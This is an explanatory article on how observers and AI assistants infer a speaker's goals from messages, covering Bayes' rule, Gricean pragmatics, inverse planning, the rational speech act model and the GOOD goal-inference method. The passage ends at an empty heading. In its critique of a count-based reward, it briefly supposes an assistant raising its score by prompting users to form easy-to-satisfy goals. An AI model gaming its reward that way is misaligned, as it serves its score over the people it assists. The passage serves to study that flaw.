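# Inferring an Agent's Goals from the Messages It Sends

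## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Inferring an agent's goals from its messages means working out what it is trying to achieve from what it says or writes, including goals it never mentions. People do this in nearly every conversation. Since the 1970s, researchers in linguistics, psychology and computer science have tried to state the reasoning formally, partly to explain how people understand each other and partly to build machines that respond to what a user wants. Most of their models assume that people speak for a purpose. An observer who knows roughly how purposes lead to words can then reason back from the words to the purpose. Here, the speaker is the agent, human or machine, whose goal is being inferred, and the observer is whoever tries to infer it.

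*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A person and a robot move about a maze that holds four gems: red, yellow, blue and green. The person wants one of them, and the robot is there to help. The person can walk straight to the green gem. The other three gems and the robot are behind a red door and a blue door. The red gem is nearer the red door, while the yellow and blue gems are nearer the blue one. The person says, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

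An onlooker who does not know which gem the person wants can use the request to narrow down the options. The way to the green gem has no door, and someone who wanted the red gem would more sensibly have asked for the red door. That leaves the yellow and blue gems, and the word "blue" in the request doesn't help the onlooker choose between them because it describes the door.

### Meaning, request and goal

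The person's sentence is literally a yes-or-no question about what the robot can do, but the person is using it to ask the robot to unlock a door. The person's goal is to get a gem, which the sentence doesn't mention.

Listeners interpret some questions as requests so easily that they rarely notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example "Could you close the door?", to which people usually respond by closing the door rather than answering "Yes". The literal reading can still be the right one. In Perrault and Allen's *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), a parent leaving a child at a railway station asks, "Do you know when the train leaves?" The parent wants a yes or no answer and doesn't need to be told the time.

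Inferring the goal behind a request differs from recognising the request, because the speaker may not intend anyone to infer the goal. In another of Perrault and Allen's examples, a customer asks a store clerk where the steaks are, and the clerk replies, "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to fetch them, although the customer may have meant to fetch them without help. Perrault and Allen also borrow a case from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which a man throws a coin out of the window, expecting a greedy companion to run out after it. The man wants the companion gone, but he has not communicated this, since communication would require the companion to recognise the intention. A theory of meaning can leave such a goal aside, but anyone inferring a speaker's goals has to consider what the speaker keeps back as well as what the speaker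 means to convey.

### Bayes' rule

The usual way to write the inference is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(goal | message) ∝ P(message | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer assigns to a goal before the message arrives. P(message | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that a speaker with that goal would send this message. A speaker model is a rule that gives this probability for every goal and message. P(goal | message) is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the observer accounts for the message. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the likelihood by the prior for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

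With invented figures, the onlooker's reasoning about the gems might run as follows.

| Gem | Prior | Likelihood of this request | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.40 |
| Yellow | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.40 |
| Red | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Green | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

The prior matters most when the message fits several goals equally well. An onlooker who knows that the person already owns a yellow gem might start with a probability of 0.1 for yellow and 0.3 for each of the others. The same request then raises blue to about 0.55 and yellow to about 0.18.

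The likelihoods are harder to justify because the sentence and the maze don't determine them. They also depend on the belief that people ask for help when they need it and ask for the door that shortens their route. If the person names doors at random, the request is equally probable under all four goals, so the posterior equals the prior. If the person sees the onlooker as a rival and wants to mislead them, a request for the blue door may even be evidence for the red gem.

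So applying the formula requires some assumption about how speakers behave, and two are most common in the literature. One is that the speaker is roughly rational and chooses messages that serve the goal. The other is that the speaker is cooperative and wants the listener to understand. A speaker can be rational without being cooperative, like the rival who misleads the onlooker.

### Conversation as purposeful action

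Both assumptions are present in Grice's work on conversation. Grice wanted to treat talking as "a special case or variety of purposive, indeed rational, behavior", a line that Goodman and Frank quote at the start of their review, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016). Under his cooperative principle, participants should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at each stage. Under his more specific maxims, they should be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. Listeners assume that speakers follow these maxims and use that assumption to infer what they mean. A listener who hears that some of the students passed an exam usually concludes that not all of them did, because a cooperative speaker who knew that all had passed would have said so. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature, and the speaker can cancel it by adding "indeed,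 all of them did".

The principle concerns the purpose of the conversation, which may be narrower than the speaker's own purpose. A salesman can answer every question truthfully and relevantly while pursuing a goal the customer would not share. The principle is also informal. Goodman and Frank report that attempts to formalise the maxims ran into difficulty, and that informal theories of this kind predict only the direction of an effect, whereas people's judgments in experiments vary by degree.

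Computer scientists approached the problem through planning. Perrault and Allen's paper is among the first computational treatments, though they cite an earlier attempt by Bruce in 1975. A planning program has a set of actions, each with preconditions and effects, and searches for a sequence that leads from the current state to a desired one. Perrault and Allen treated requesting and informing as such actions, then reasoned in reverse, from actions to goals. One of their rules is that if a hearer believes someone wants to perform an action, the hearer may plausibly believe that person wants its effects. By chaining such rules, the hearer can infer the plan behind a question from its surface form.

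Their account explains some facts that a list of stock phrases would not. "Do you want to pass the salt?" can serve as a request, but "Do I want the salt?" cannot. Nobody gains information by asking about their own state of mind, so the question has no place in a sensible plan. The account also allows two routes to the same helpful reply. Someone who hears "Can you tell me the secret?" may take it as a plain question, guess that the asker wants to know it, and tell it out of kindness. Or they may see that the asker intended them to make that guess, in which case the asker has made a request.

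Allen's program applied the theory by simulating an information clerk at a railway station, a setting chosen because conversations there are short and serve a limited set of goals. It took in simple English sentences and returned the speech acts it recognised. It was weak at choosing between explanations, because several rules could apply at once and none guaranteed a correct conclusion. The program relied on heuristics to rate how plausible each outcome was.

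### Inverse planning

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) replaced rules of thumb with probabilities. Their opening example is a woman walking down a street who pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Inverse planning means inferring the goal that would have made the behaviour a sensible plan. It depends on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the principle of rationality, which is that people tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs.

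Baker and colleagues use the Bayes' rule given above, with actions in place of messages and the environment as a further known quantity. A planner computes the likelihood by working out how much effort it takes to reach each goal from each position, then assuming that the agent usually, but not always, takes the step that requires the least effort. A single number, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the agent does so. This improved on earlier probabilistic methods, which needed someone to supply the probability of each action under each goal in advance or estimate it from a large body of recorded behaviour. A planner can compute that probability even for a situation nobody has observed.

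In their first experiment, sixteen people watched a dot move through mazes towards one of three marked goals and rated, at set moments, how likely each goal was. Each maze contained a wall, sometimes with a gap in it. When the dot went round the wall even though the gap offered a shorter way to one of the goals, viewers gave that goal a low probability early on, presumably because a dot heading there would have gone through the gap. Viewers were comparing the dot's path with the one it could have taken, much as the onlooker compares the request for the blue door with the request for the red one. The model that best matched their ratings allowed the agent to change its goal along the way, and it did better than a simple heuristic that uses only the latest move.

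What an observer infers about the woman in the street still depends on which explanations the observer considers. An observer using a model with one fixed goal can explain her turn only as noise, but a model that allows changes of goal, or errands on the way to a final destination, provides better explanations.

A dot in a maze has at most nine moves at each step, but a speaker can choose from an unlimited number of sentences, many of which would serve the same purpose. The rational speech act (RSA) model, which Goodman and Frank review, handles this by comparing what the speaker said with a set of alternative utterances. Its speaker favours the utterance that would best inform a listener who takes words literally, and its listener uses Bayes' rule to infer what the speaker meant from that choice. In its simplest form, the model recovers a fact the speaker wants to convey, such as which of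 several people is a friend. Extensions let the listener reason about the speaker's purposes as well, which helps to explain irony and exaggeration. Rationality in the model is something listeners assume about speakers, an assumption Goodman and Frank call "perhaps optimistic", and how rational speakers really are is a separate question.

Researchers now commonly treat inverse planning and RSA as the same kind of method. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes both as ways of inferring hidden mental states from approximately rational behaviour, and Ying and colleagues combine ideas from both in their model of the gem hunt.

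### Who is observing

An observer's position affects what they can infer. Much of the relevant work goes back to the psychologist Herbert Clark. Clark and Murphy (1982) argue in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference* that speakers shape each utterance for particular listeners, and that those listeners rely on this. For example, Anne might mention "the man you met yesterday" to Pierre, who met a dozen men that day. Pierre concludes that she means Jacques because she must have expected him to work out whom she meant, and Jacques is the only one they both know he met.

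Clark and Murphy describe an experiment in which a researcher handed students a photograph of President Reagan standing next to his budget director, David Stockman. When asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", the students named Reagan. When asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", only two of 20 took the question to be about Reagan. Both questions used the phrase "this man", and the students worked out whom it referred to from what the speaker seemed to expect them to know.

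A bystander reading messages meant for others lacks this support. The speaker has not allowed for what the bystander knows, and may be relying on something the bystander has never heard of. Suppose the person and the robot both know that the lock on the red door is jammed. Someone who wants the red gem would then ask for the blue door, and an onlooker who does not know about the lock will wrongly count that request as evidence against the red gem. Speakers sometimes make matters worse on purpose. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) cite research on partners who tried to conceal from overhearers what they were referring to. Even speakers who are not concealing anything have little reason to adjust to an overhearer. *Remembering conversation in group settings* cites studies in which speakers said less, and said different things, when the person they were talking to was distracted, but it predicts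 no such adjustment for a distracted overhearer.

Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, point out that most computer models of dialogue are in the bystander's position, because they learn from transcripts of conversations they took no part in. In a pilot study, they gave three people the record of a game in which one player instructs another to rebuild a picture, and asked them to decide at 90 points whether they would request clarification. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the three scored 0.10 among themselves, and 0.02 once the original player's decisions were included. With only three annotators, this is weak evidence, and the low agreement among them suggests that people differ in when they ask, whether they are taking part or overhearing. Overhearing also has some advantages. Madureira and Schlangen cite experiments in which overhearers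 followed instructions more easily from a dialogue than from a monologue.

An assistant that takes part in the task, like the robot in the maze, receives the message and also has to act on it. It can often ask when it is unsure. It may also be able to help before it knows the goal, since unlocking the blue door helps equally whether the person wants the blue gem or the yellow one. Ying and colleagues note that an assistant using their model should ignore its own actions when inferring the goal, whereas an outside observer can learn from the actions of both partners.

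An assistance game formalizes the assistant's position. Its two players, a human and a machine, act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, the rule that scores how good each outcome is. The machine starts with a prior over possible reward functions and has to infer the right one from what the human does and says, while acting to serve it. Because both players gain when the machine understands the reward function, the human has a reason to behave informatively, and the machine has a reason to watch, wait or ask whenever the information is worth the delay. Ying and colleagues credit the formulation to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who published it in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

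### The steps in order

Whatever the observer's position, a full treatment of the problem goes through the same steps.

1. List the goals the speaker might have. There are four in the maze, but far more for someone writing to a general-purpose assistant, and no message can raise the probability of a goal that is missing from the list.
2. Model the speaker, by stating how probable each message would be under each goal.
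3. Update the prior to a posterior with Bayes' rule as messages and actions come in.
4. Check the assumptions that the speaker is roughly rational and cooperative, since a failure of either can produce a confident wrong answer.
5. Act on the result, which may mean helping at once, asking a question or holding back.
6. Keep up with changes. A person who asked for the blue door may give up on the blue gem halfway there, and the earlier request is then a poor guide.
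7. Test the inferences against the goals speakers really had. This includes calibration: of all the goals to which the observer gave a 40% chance, about 40% should turn out to be right.

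## Listing the goals a speaker might have

An observer can only work out the probability of a goal they have thought of, so goal inference starts with a list of possible goals. In the maze the list was easy to write, because the goal was one of four gems. It is much harder to write for a shopping assistant that receives the message "I want to bake a cake". The customer's goal might be a particular basket of groceries, a balance between taste and price, or just a cake, and the message doesn't show where the list should end.

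### How to write a goal down

The simplest approach is to write a goal as a set of end states. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, where the reward is 1 in states that satisfy the goal and 0 in all others. For the customer, the end states are the shopping carts they would be happy to pay for. This suits a planning program, which can search for a way to reach one of these states and check whether it has succeeded. But because every outcome either satisfies the goal or fails it, the definition can't represent a customer who prefers fresh strawberries but would take frozen ones if the fresh cost twice as much.

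A reward function can express that kind of preference. The designer chooses some features, such as price, freshness and sweetness, and the observer infers how much weight the speaker gives to each. This handles compromises well, but only among the features the designer chose. If the customer cares about packaging and the function has no term for it, the observer will attribute the customer's choices to chance or to some other feature. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, objects to both map coordinates and reward weights because they restrict the goals a system can learn.

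The group instead writes goals as sentences, such as "a vanilla cake for 12 people with no dairy". Almost any goal fits in a sentence, and the customer can read and correct it. It can also be as vague as the customer's idea of what they want. However, a sentence doesn't specify how to test whether the goal has been met. Someone has to judge whether a cart of groceries satisfies "light and not too sweet", and Ma and colleagues leave this to a language model. Sentences also overlap. Bayes' rule divides probability among goals that exclude one another, but anyone who wants a vanilla cake for 12 also wants a vanilla cake. An observer who lists both has to decide whether they are separate alternatives or one is a more detailed version of the other.

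### Fixed lists and priors

With a short, fixed list, the observer can calculate the probability of each goal exactly. In Ying and colleagues' model of the gem hunt, the observer updates the probability that each gem is the goal after the request and again after every move by the person or the robot. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* that the amount of computation is proportional to the number of goals, because the observer has to simulate a plan for each one at every step.

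The list also needs priors. Their effect is easiest to see when Bayes' rule compares two goals:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the message under one goal divided by its probability under the other. Suppose an assistant thinks a customer is three times as likely to be baking a cake as a loaf of bread. If the customer says "I need flour", which cake and bread bakers are about equally likely to say, the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay at about 3 to 1. If the customer says "I need yeast", which a bread baker is 20 times as likely to say as a cake baker, the odds become 3 to 20 and bread has a probability of about 87%. A poor prior therefore does the most harm early in a conversation, when messages are often vague.

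Many models give every goal the same prior, so the probability that a customer wants cake depends on how the designer divides up the list. If the list is "cake" and "bread", cake has a probability of one half. If it is "vanilla cake", "chocolate cake" and "bread", cake has a probability of two thirds, although the designer has learned nothing new about the customer.

Data on how common each goal is can help if it suits the situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied a game in which people guess what word someone is spelling, and based the prior on how often each word occurs in English. The raw frequencies matched people's guesses poorly, but flattening them to give rare words a higher probability improved the match. People seem to expect a wider range of words in a word game than in ordinary writing.

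Leaving a goal off the list effectively gives it a prior probability of zero, which no message can raise because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero.

### Why a fixed list fails in conversation

Ma and colleagues use a cake example to show the problem with listing every possible goal in advance. A customer starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows it to "vanilla cake for 12", adds "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question, and later names some brands. The list would need an entry for each combination of these details. Ten flavours, five sizes and any mixture of six dietary restrictions already make 3,200 goals, not counting brands. Even a list that long would omit some customers' goals. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, one simulated customer wants a lavender cake with honey buttercream and edible flowers, and another chooses dinner by tarot readings.

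A longer list would not solve the whole problem, because the standard assistance game also assumes that the human's goal stays the same. If the customer has always avoided dairy, "no dairy" is evidence about a goal they had from the start, and Bayes' rule can handle it as long as that goal is listed. But if the customer asks for no dairy because a guest has just phoned to mention an allergy, the goal itself has changed. In an intermediate case, the customer had no view about frosting until the assistant asked. Ma and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people often construct their preferences as they go instead of recalling existing ones.

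### Open-universe assistance games

To allow for this, Ma and colleagues propose the open-universe assistance game, which replaces the human's single hidden preference with a set of preferences that can grow, shrink and change from one step to the next. The game therefore includes a probability distribution over the next set of preferences, as well as the usual one over the next state of the world.

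They borrowed the idea from decision problems in which an agent doesn't know how many objects exist, such as a shopper in a store with an unknown stock. Here the unknown number of things is the number of goals. The reward is a count:

reward = number of the human's current goals that the state of the world satisfies

Once the flour is in the cart, the goal of buying flour is satisfied and drops off the list.

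The count is a crude measure of what people want. It gives "no dairy" the same value as "get candles", though breaking the first could make a guest ill. "No dairy" is also a different sort of goal, because the assistant must respect it until the customer has paid. An assistant that ticked it off early might add butter later. The assistant's questions can also lead the customer to form new goals, so an assistant that played this game perfectly might raise its count by prompting goals that are easy to satisfy. Ma and colleagues present goals as one practical case of a broader framework that could include constraints, which would deal with the first two problems but not obviously with the third.

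### GOOD, step by step

Nobody can solve such a game exactly, because the space of possible sentences is too large. Ma and colleagues (August 2025, revised 2026) offer an approximation called GOOD ("GOals from Open-ended Dialogue"), which they do not claim is optimal. GOOD keeps a list of *goal sets*, each a guess at everything the user currently wants. At the start, the list holds only a placeholder meaning "something else".

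After each stretch of dialogue, a language model reads the conversation and the current list of goal sets, then proposes a few new sets of up to eight goals each. The goals should be a mixture of vague and specific, and can include things the user has only hinted at. The model then removes goal sets that are irrelevant, unsafe or very repetitive.

The next step is to rank the goal sets, using one of two designs. One prompts a language model to choose the most likely set. The other runs a tournament in which the model compares two sets at a time and decides which better represents what the user wants. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If both sets seem equally likely, each gets one win point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one loss point.

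The points feed into a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. Its two parameters, α and β, are the win points plus one and the loss points plus one. Its mean and variance are:

mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1))

GOOD treats a goal set as certain enough to act on if the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. Suppose the customer asks for a dairy-free vanilla cake for 12, and the system compares every pair among four invented goal sets.

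| Goal set | Win points | Loss points | α | β | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla cake for 12, no dairy | 6 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.012 |
| Vanilla cake for 12, with butter | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.625 | 0.026 |
| Chocolate cake | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.143 | 0.015 |
| Loaf of bread | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.143 | 0.015 |

Only the first set passes. Chocolate cake and bread have low variances because the evidence against them is fairly strong. The thresholds are strict. A set with two wins and no losses has a mean of 0.833 and fails, and a set with one loss needs eight wins to pass. The system sends the successful sets to a planner, which chooses actions such as searching the store or adding an item to the cart. It also sends the uncertain sets, labelled as such, so that the planner can ask about them.

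A mean in this system estimates how often a goal set would win a comparison, so 0.875 is not an 87.5% chance that the customer wants that cake. The four means add up to about 1.8, while posterior probabilities would add up to one. Scoring goals this way helps when the list contains two wordings of the same goal, because they tie and both keep a high score, while Bayes' rule would split the probability between them. The variance is less trustworthy because it shrinks with more comparisons as though each were new evidence, but they all come from one language model reading one conversation. If the model's interpretation of "no dairy" is wrong, it will probably be wrong in every comparison.

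The October 2024 version of the method was closer to Bayes' rule. It prompted a language model to role-play a person with a particular goal, then measured how probable the user's words were under that role. Doing this for each goal gave the likelihoods. It also did this for a role with no stated goal, which helped detect when the list was missing a goal. For example, if the list contains only "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", and the user says "I'd like something refreshing", those words are more probable from a person with no particular goal than from someone who wants cocoa or noodles, so the system proposes new goals. The later version keeps a placeholder for this purpose, but uses a comparison to decide whether the placeholder fits better than the listed goals.

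### How well GOOD works

Ma and colleagues' most informative result, from the revised version, compares ranking candidate goals with proposing them. When the true goal was among the candidates, GOOD's tournament picked it every time, while directly prompting a language model succeeded between 55.6% and 63.3% of the time. When the system also had to generate the candidates, every method scored between 26.7% and 36.7%, and the tournament lost its advantage.

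Generated candidates may be harder to tell apart, which could account for some of the fall. Most of it probably comes from lists that never contained the right goal, which a better ranking method can't fix. An assistant working from such a list may also look more certain than it should, because one goal set can win the tournament even when every set is wrong. The only safeguard is the placeholder, which works only if the language model detects that nothing on the list fits.

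Ma and colleagues compared GOOD in full conversations with a *full-context* assistant, which chose its actions from the whole transcript without keeping a list of goals. The tests included grocery shopping for ten customers and a simulated household robot that prepared breakfast or arranged a desk for four users. A language model played the users from written profiles, instructed not to reveal their preferences too quickly. Language models also graded the results.

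In the August 2025 version, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini making the decisions, the full-context assistant scored 76% on groceries and GOOD's tournament scored 80%. On household tasks, the full-context assistant scored only 32%, against GOOD's 66%, because it often talked at length and then repeated useless actions. GOOD took about 14 minutes for a household task, compared with four for the full-context assistant. Choosing goals with a simple prompt did better than the tournament on groceries with this model (84%) but worse with o4-mini, so the results support keeping a list of goals more clearly than they support the tournament.

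The revision adds coding cases. In ten, the assistant had to write short Python functions to a user's taste, and in five it had to repair a single file in an existing project. Ma and colleagues report that GOOD matched users' intentions better in coding too. Each repair should take a programmer less than 15 minutes, so the repairs test how well the assistant infers preferences about style and communication more than how well it works out a large, unclear aim.

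Because the grader was itself a language model, Ma and colleagues checked it against human raters on three runs of each method.

| Method | Groceries, people | Groceries, model | Household, people | Household, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 65% | 76% | 44% | 29% |
| GOOD, tournament | 75% | 82% | 63% | 76% |
| GOOD, simple prompt | 77% | 84% | 62% | 48% |

The reported correlation between people and the model is 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for household tasks. These figures match what one gets by correlating the three averages in each pair of columns, so each rests on only three data points. In the household test, people saw almost no difference between the two forms of GOOD, while the model's scores for them differed by 28 points. Both people and the model ranked the two forms above the full-context assistant, which is the finding this check supports best.

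Under the revised version's scoring rules, a high average score can also hide the mistakes that matter most when an assistant gets a goal wrong. For a customer with a nut allergy, required ingredients count for 40% of the score, optional ones for 30% and avoiding forbidden items for 30%, and a single forbidden item removes 70% of that last part. A cart with every required ingredient, one item from each of the two optional groups and a bag of almonds would still get 8 out of 10, though most shoppers with a nut allergy would call it a failure.

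Ma and colleagues also scored interpretability, meaning how easily a reader can trace the assistant's actions back to its goals. They instructed the grader to treat a lack of explicit goal reasoning as a failure in itself, so the comparison assistants, which showed no such reasoning, were bound to lose marks. The score confirms that GOOD displays its goals, which its design already guarantees. It is poor evidence that those goals are right or that the comparison assistants had misunderstood the user.

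### Proposing goals and filtering them

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues took a psychological approach to open-ended lists of goals, using a task that let them compare a short, changing list with a complete one. In their game, Block Words, people watch someone stack lettered blocks and try to guess the word. The answer can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell. Each scenario had between 145 and 807 possible words, few enough for a computer to check every one.

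Their model keeps only a handful of guesses. After each move, it proposes words that would complete the letters stacked so far, using statistics about which letters tend to go together. It then uses inverse planning to favour words that make all the moves so far look sensible. If someone puts *i* on top of *n* and *k*, the model is likely to propose "pink". If they then put *t* on top of *p*, "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone spelling it would have had no reason to cover the *p*. Unlike GOOD, the model also corrects for the way it finds its guesses. It divides each word's weight by the probability of proposing it, so that words don't gain an advantage just because they are easy to propose.

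The team compared the model's guesses with those of 100 people, using an overlap score where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored highest, at about 0.35, when it kept just two guesses at a time. Checking every word scored 0.31, and proposing words without inverse planning scored between 0.30 and 0.32. These differences are small, and the overlap between one half of the participants and the other was only 0.44. Still, the model did about as well at finding the right word as checking every word did, with much less computation.

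The model also reproduced a human mistake. When the first few moves suggested the wrong word, people tended to stick with it even after later evidence pointed to another, and so did the model when it kept few guesses. People may be even more stubborn than the published results suggest, because the team excluded 139 of the 800 responses, those in which participants added guesses but never removed any. The team treated these as failures to follow the instructions, but some of those participants may have seen no reason to drop a guess.

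In Block Words, the agent acts but sends no messages, and its possible goals come from a dictionary. The approach would be harder to apply to the cake example, which has no complete list to check guesses against and no simple rule for completing a half-expressed wish. GOOD uses a language model to propose goals, and its success rate of about a third suggests that this is difficult. Its grocery and household tests used small models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may well propose better goals.

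### Writing a model of the situation on the fly

A list of goals helps little unless the observer can also predict how someone with each goal would behave, and designers have usually programmed these predictions by hand for each setting. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, had a language model write the program instead. In their system, LIRAS, the language model turns a description in words and a series of pictures into a small formal model. This model sets out the objects, the possible actions and the agent's possible goals, and gives each goal the same prior probability. An ordinary inverse planning program then calculates the probabilities.

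Because LIRAS writes a new model for each situation, it can also choose a suitable form for the goals. For a maze with gems, it lists end states. For a test in which an astronaut crosses alien terrain to collect packages, it instead infers how hard each kind of ground is to cross and how much each package is worth.

Across nine sets of judgments, LIRAS's answers correlated with people's at 0.74 to 0.87. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the language model inside LIRAS, scored 0.01 to 0.50 when it answered alone. Gemini did little better when it was given the formal model but had to estimate the probabilities without the planning program, so most of the benefit came from the explicit calculation. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model from 2025, scored 0.33 to 0.81 and did better than LIRAS on three of the nine sets.

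In one maze, the description of the rules affects people's judgments about an agent's goal. The agent walks towards a blue key. If each key opens only one door, people think the agent is probably after gem B. If the rules say that keys can be reused, the same steps fit gem A equally well, and people's judgments shift accordingly. LIRAS made the same shift. The language models working alone did not, and all of them rated gem B as more likely when keys could be reused. OpenAI's o3 had rated the two gems about equally likely under the one-door rule, where people favoured B.

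LIRAS needs a description of the possible actions and rules, and it works only in simple grid worlds. The description also supplies the goals it considers, which in the maze are four gems. LIRAS can build a short list of goals for a new situation, but in the maze it can't add a fifth when the agent does something that none of the four explains.

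## Modelling how a goal leads to a message

Once observers have a list of goals, they need a speaker model to supply the likelihoods. The likelihoods in the maze example were invented, but the rational speech act (RSA) model calculates them from what the words mean and what else the speaker could have said.

### The RSA equations

The calculation starts with an imaginary *literal listener*, who knows what words mean and believes them but never wonders why the speaker chose them. After hearing message m, the literal listener gives goal g this probability:

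L₀(g | m) ∝ true(m, g) × P(g)

Here true(m, g) is 1 if the message correctly describes what someone with that goal wants, and 0 otherwise. P(g) is the prior. The literal listener rules out the goals that don't fit the message and divides the probability among the rest.

The speaker wants this listener to settle on the right goal, but also wants to save effort. The value of a message to the speaker, called its utility, is:

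U(m, g) = ln L₀(g | m) − cost(m)

The first term measures how informative the message is. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the literal listener assigns to the right goal, so it is 0 if the listener is certain of that goal, −0.69 if the listener gives it a probability of one half, and minus infinity if the message is false. The second term, cost(m), covers anything that makes the message harder to produce, such as its length or an unfamiliar word.

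The speaker model turns utilities into probabilities:

S₁(m | g) = exp(α × U(m, g)) / Σ exp(α × U(m′, g))

Here exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over every message m′ the speaker could have sent, including m. When the rationality parameter α is 0, the speaker chooses at random. When it is 1 and messages have no cost, the speaker chooses each message in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would give the right goal after receiving it. As α rises, the speaker comes closer to always sending the best message.

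The observer, whom researchers in this field call the *pragmatic listener*, then applies Bayes' rule with the speaker model as the likelihood:

L₁(g | m) ∝ S₁(m | g) × P(g)

*The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) connects these equations to Grice's maxims. The speaker avoids false messages because such messages have a utility of minus infinity, prefers informative ones because of the logarithm, and keeps messages short because of the cost term. Unlike the maxims, the equations also determine how much informativeness a speaker will give up to save a given amount of effort.

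### Coffee or herbal tea

Suppose a café customer wants either coffee or herbal tea, and the two are equally likely. The customer can say "something hot", which is true of both drinks, or "coffee". The cost term is zero for both messages, and α is 1.

| | "Something hot" | "Coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probability of coffee | 1/2 | 1 |
| Literal listener's probability of tea | 1/2 | 0 |
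| How often a coffee-seeker says it | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| How often a tea-seeker says it | 1 | 0 |
| Observer's probability of coffee | 1/4 | 1 |

"Coffee" is twice as likely as "something hot" to lead the literal listener to the drink a coffee-seeker wants, so the coffee-seeker says "something hot" one time in three. A tea-seeker always says "something hot" because it is the only true message available. An observer who hears "something hot" compares these probabilities, 1/3 and 1, and concludes that the probability that the speaker wants coffee is 1/4.

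Coffee is hot, so the customer's words are consistent with wanting it. But someone who wanted coffee could have sent a clearer message, and probably would have, so the absence of that message is evidence that the customer wants something else.

The strength of this evidence depends on α. In this example, the observer's probability of coffee after "something hot" is 1 / (2 + 2^α) for any α above zero. With α at 4, a coffee-seeker says "something hot" only one time in 17, and the probability of coffee falls to 1/18, or about 0.056. The message can therefore leave coffee as a real possibility or nearly rule it out, depending on the value of α, which the observer can't see and may get wrong.

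When α is zero, the customer chooses at random among all messages, true or false, so the probability of coffee stays at one half. When α is just above zero, the probability is already close to one third, because the model now excludes false messages. A barely rational coffee-seeker divides their choices between two true messages, while a tea-seeker has only one.

Costs weaken the inference. Suppose the customer's doctor has told them to cut down on coffee and they are embarrassed to say the word. If the embarrassment adds a cost of 0.69, it cancels the advantage of being clear. A coffee-seeker then says "something hot" half the time, and the observer's probability of coffee is one third however high α is. Goodman and Frank describe experiments in which some messages cost money or took longer to type on an on-screen keyboard, and listeners took this into account when interpreting them.

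The prior also affects the result. If the customer is a regular who orders coffee nine days in ten, but the literal listener doesn't know this, "something hot" lowers the probability of coffee only to 0.75. If the literal listener does know, "something hot" is a fairly good way to ask for coffee, so the probability falls only to 0.81. Degen notes that researchers differ on whether to give the literal listener this knowledge.

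### How closely people follow the model

Goodman and Frank illustrate the same reasoning with three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with glasses only and one with neither. A speaker says, "My friend has glasses." People who know that the only other possible message was "My friend has a hat" tend to choose the face with glasses and no hat. In a similar experiment, participants split a $100 bet among the possible answers. Their average bets closely matched the model's predictions once the researchers had measured which object people favoured before hearing any message.

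The observer could go further and imagine a speaker who anticipates the observer's reasoning. In the café, one more round of reasoning would lower the probability of coffee from 1/4 to 1/6. Evidence that people reason this way is mixed. In several experiments Goodman and Frank review, participants performed at chance when a game needed deeper reasoning, although about 15% of participants in a more complex experiment showed signs of it.

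The model matches people's interpretations less well when they have strong prior expectations. If everyone knows that Alex always finishes the cookies, RSA predicts that listeners who hear "Alex ate some of the cookies" will still think Alex probably ate them all. Degen reports preliminary evidence that prior beliefs influence people's interpretations of "some" less than the model predicts, though these beliefs matter a good deal in simple games about identifying objects.

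Observers may also be unsure what kind of speaker they are dealing with. They can then infer the goal and the type of speaker, s, together:

L₁(g, s | m) ∝ S₁(m | g, s) × P(s) × P(g)

Goodman and Frank use this to explain exaggeration. When someone says their kettle cost a thousand dollars, the listener considers whether the speaker wants to report the price or complain about it. Since few kettles cost that much, complaining is the more likely goal. *(RSA)^2* (2025) takes another approach to figurative language. It models the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as irony, but not the motive for using it. That may be enough to work out that "The weather is amazing" means the weather is terrible, but an observer interested in goals often needs the motive as well.

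### From meanings to rewards

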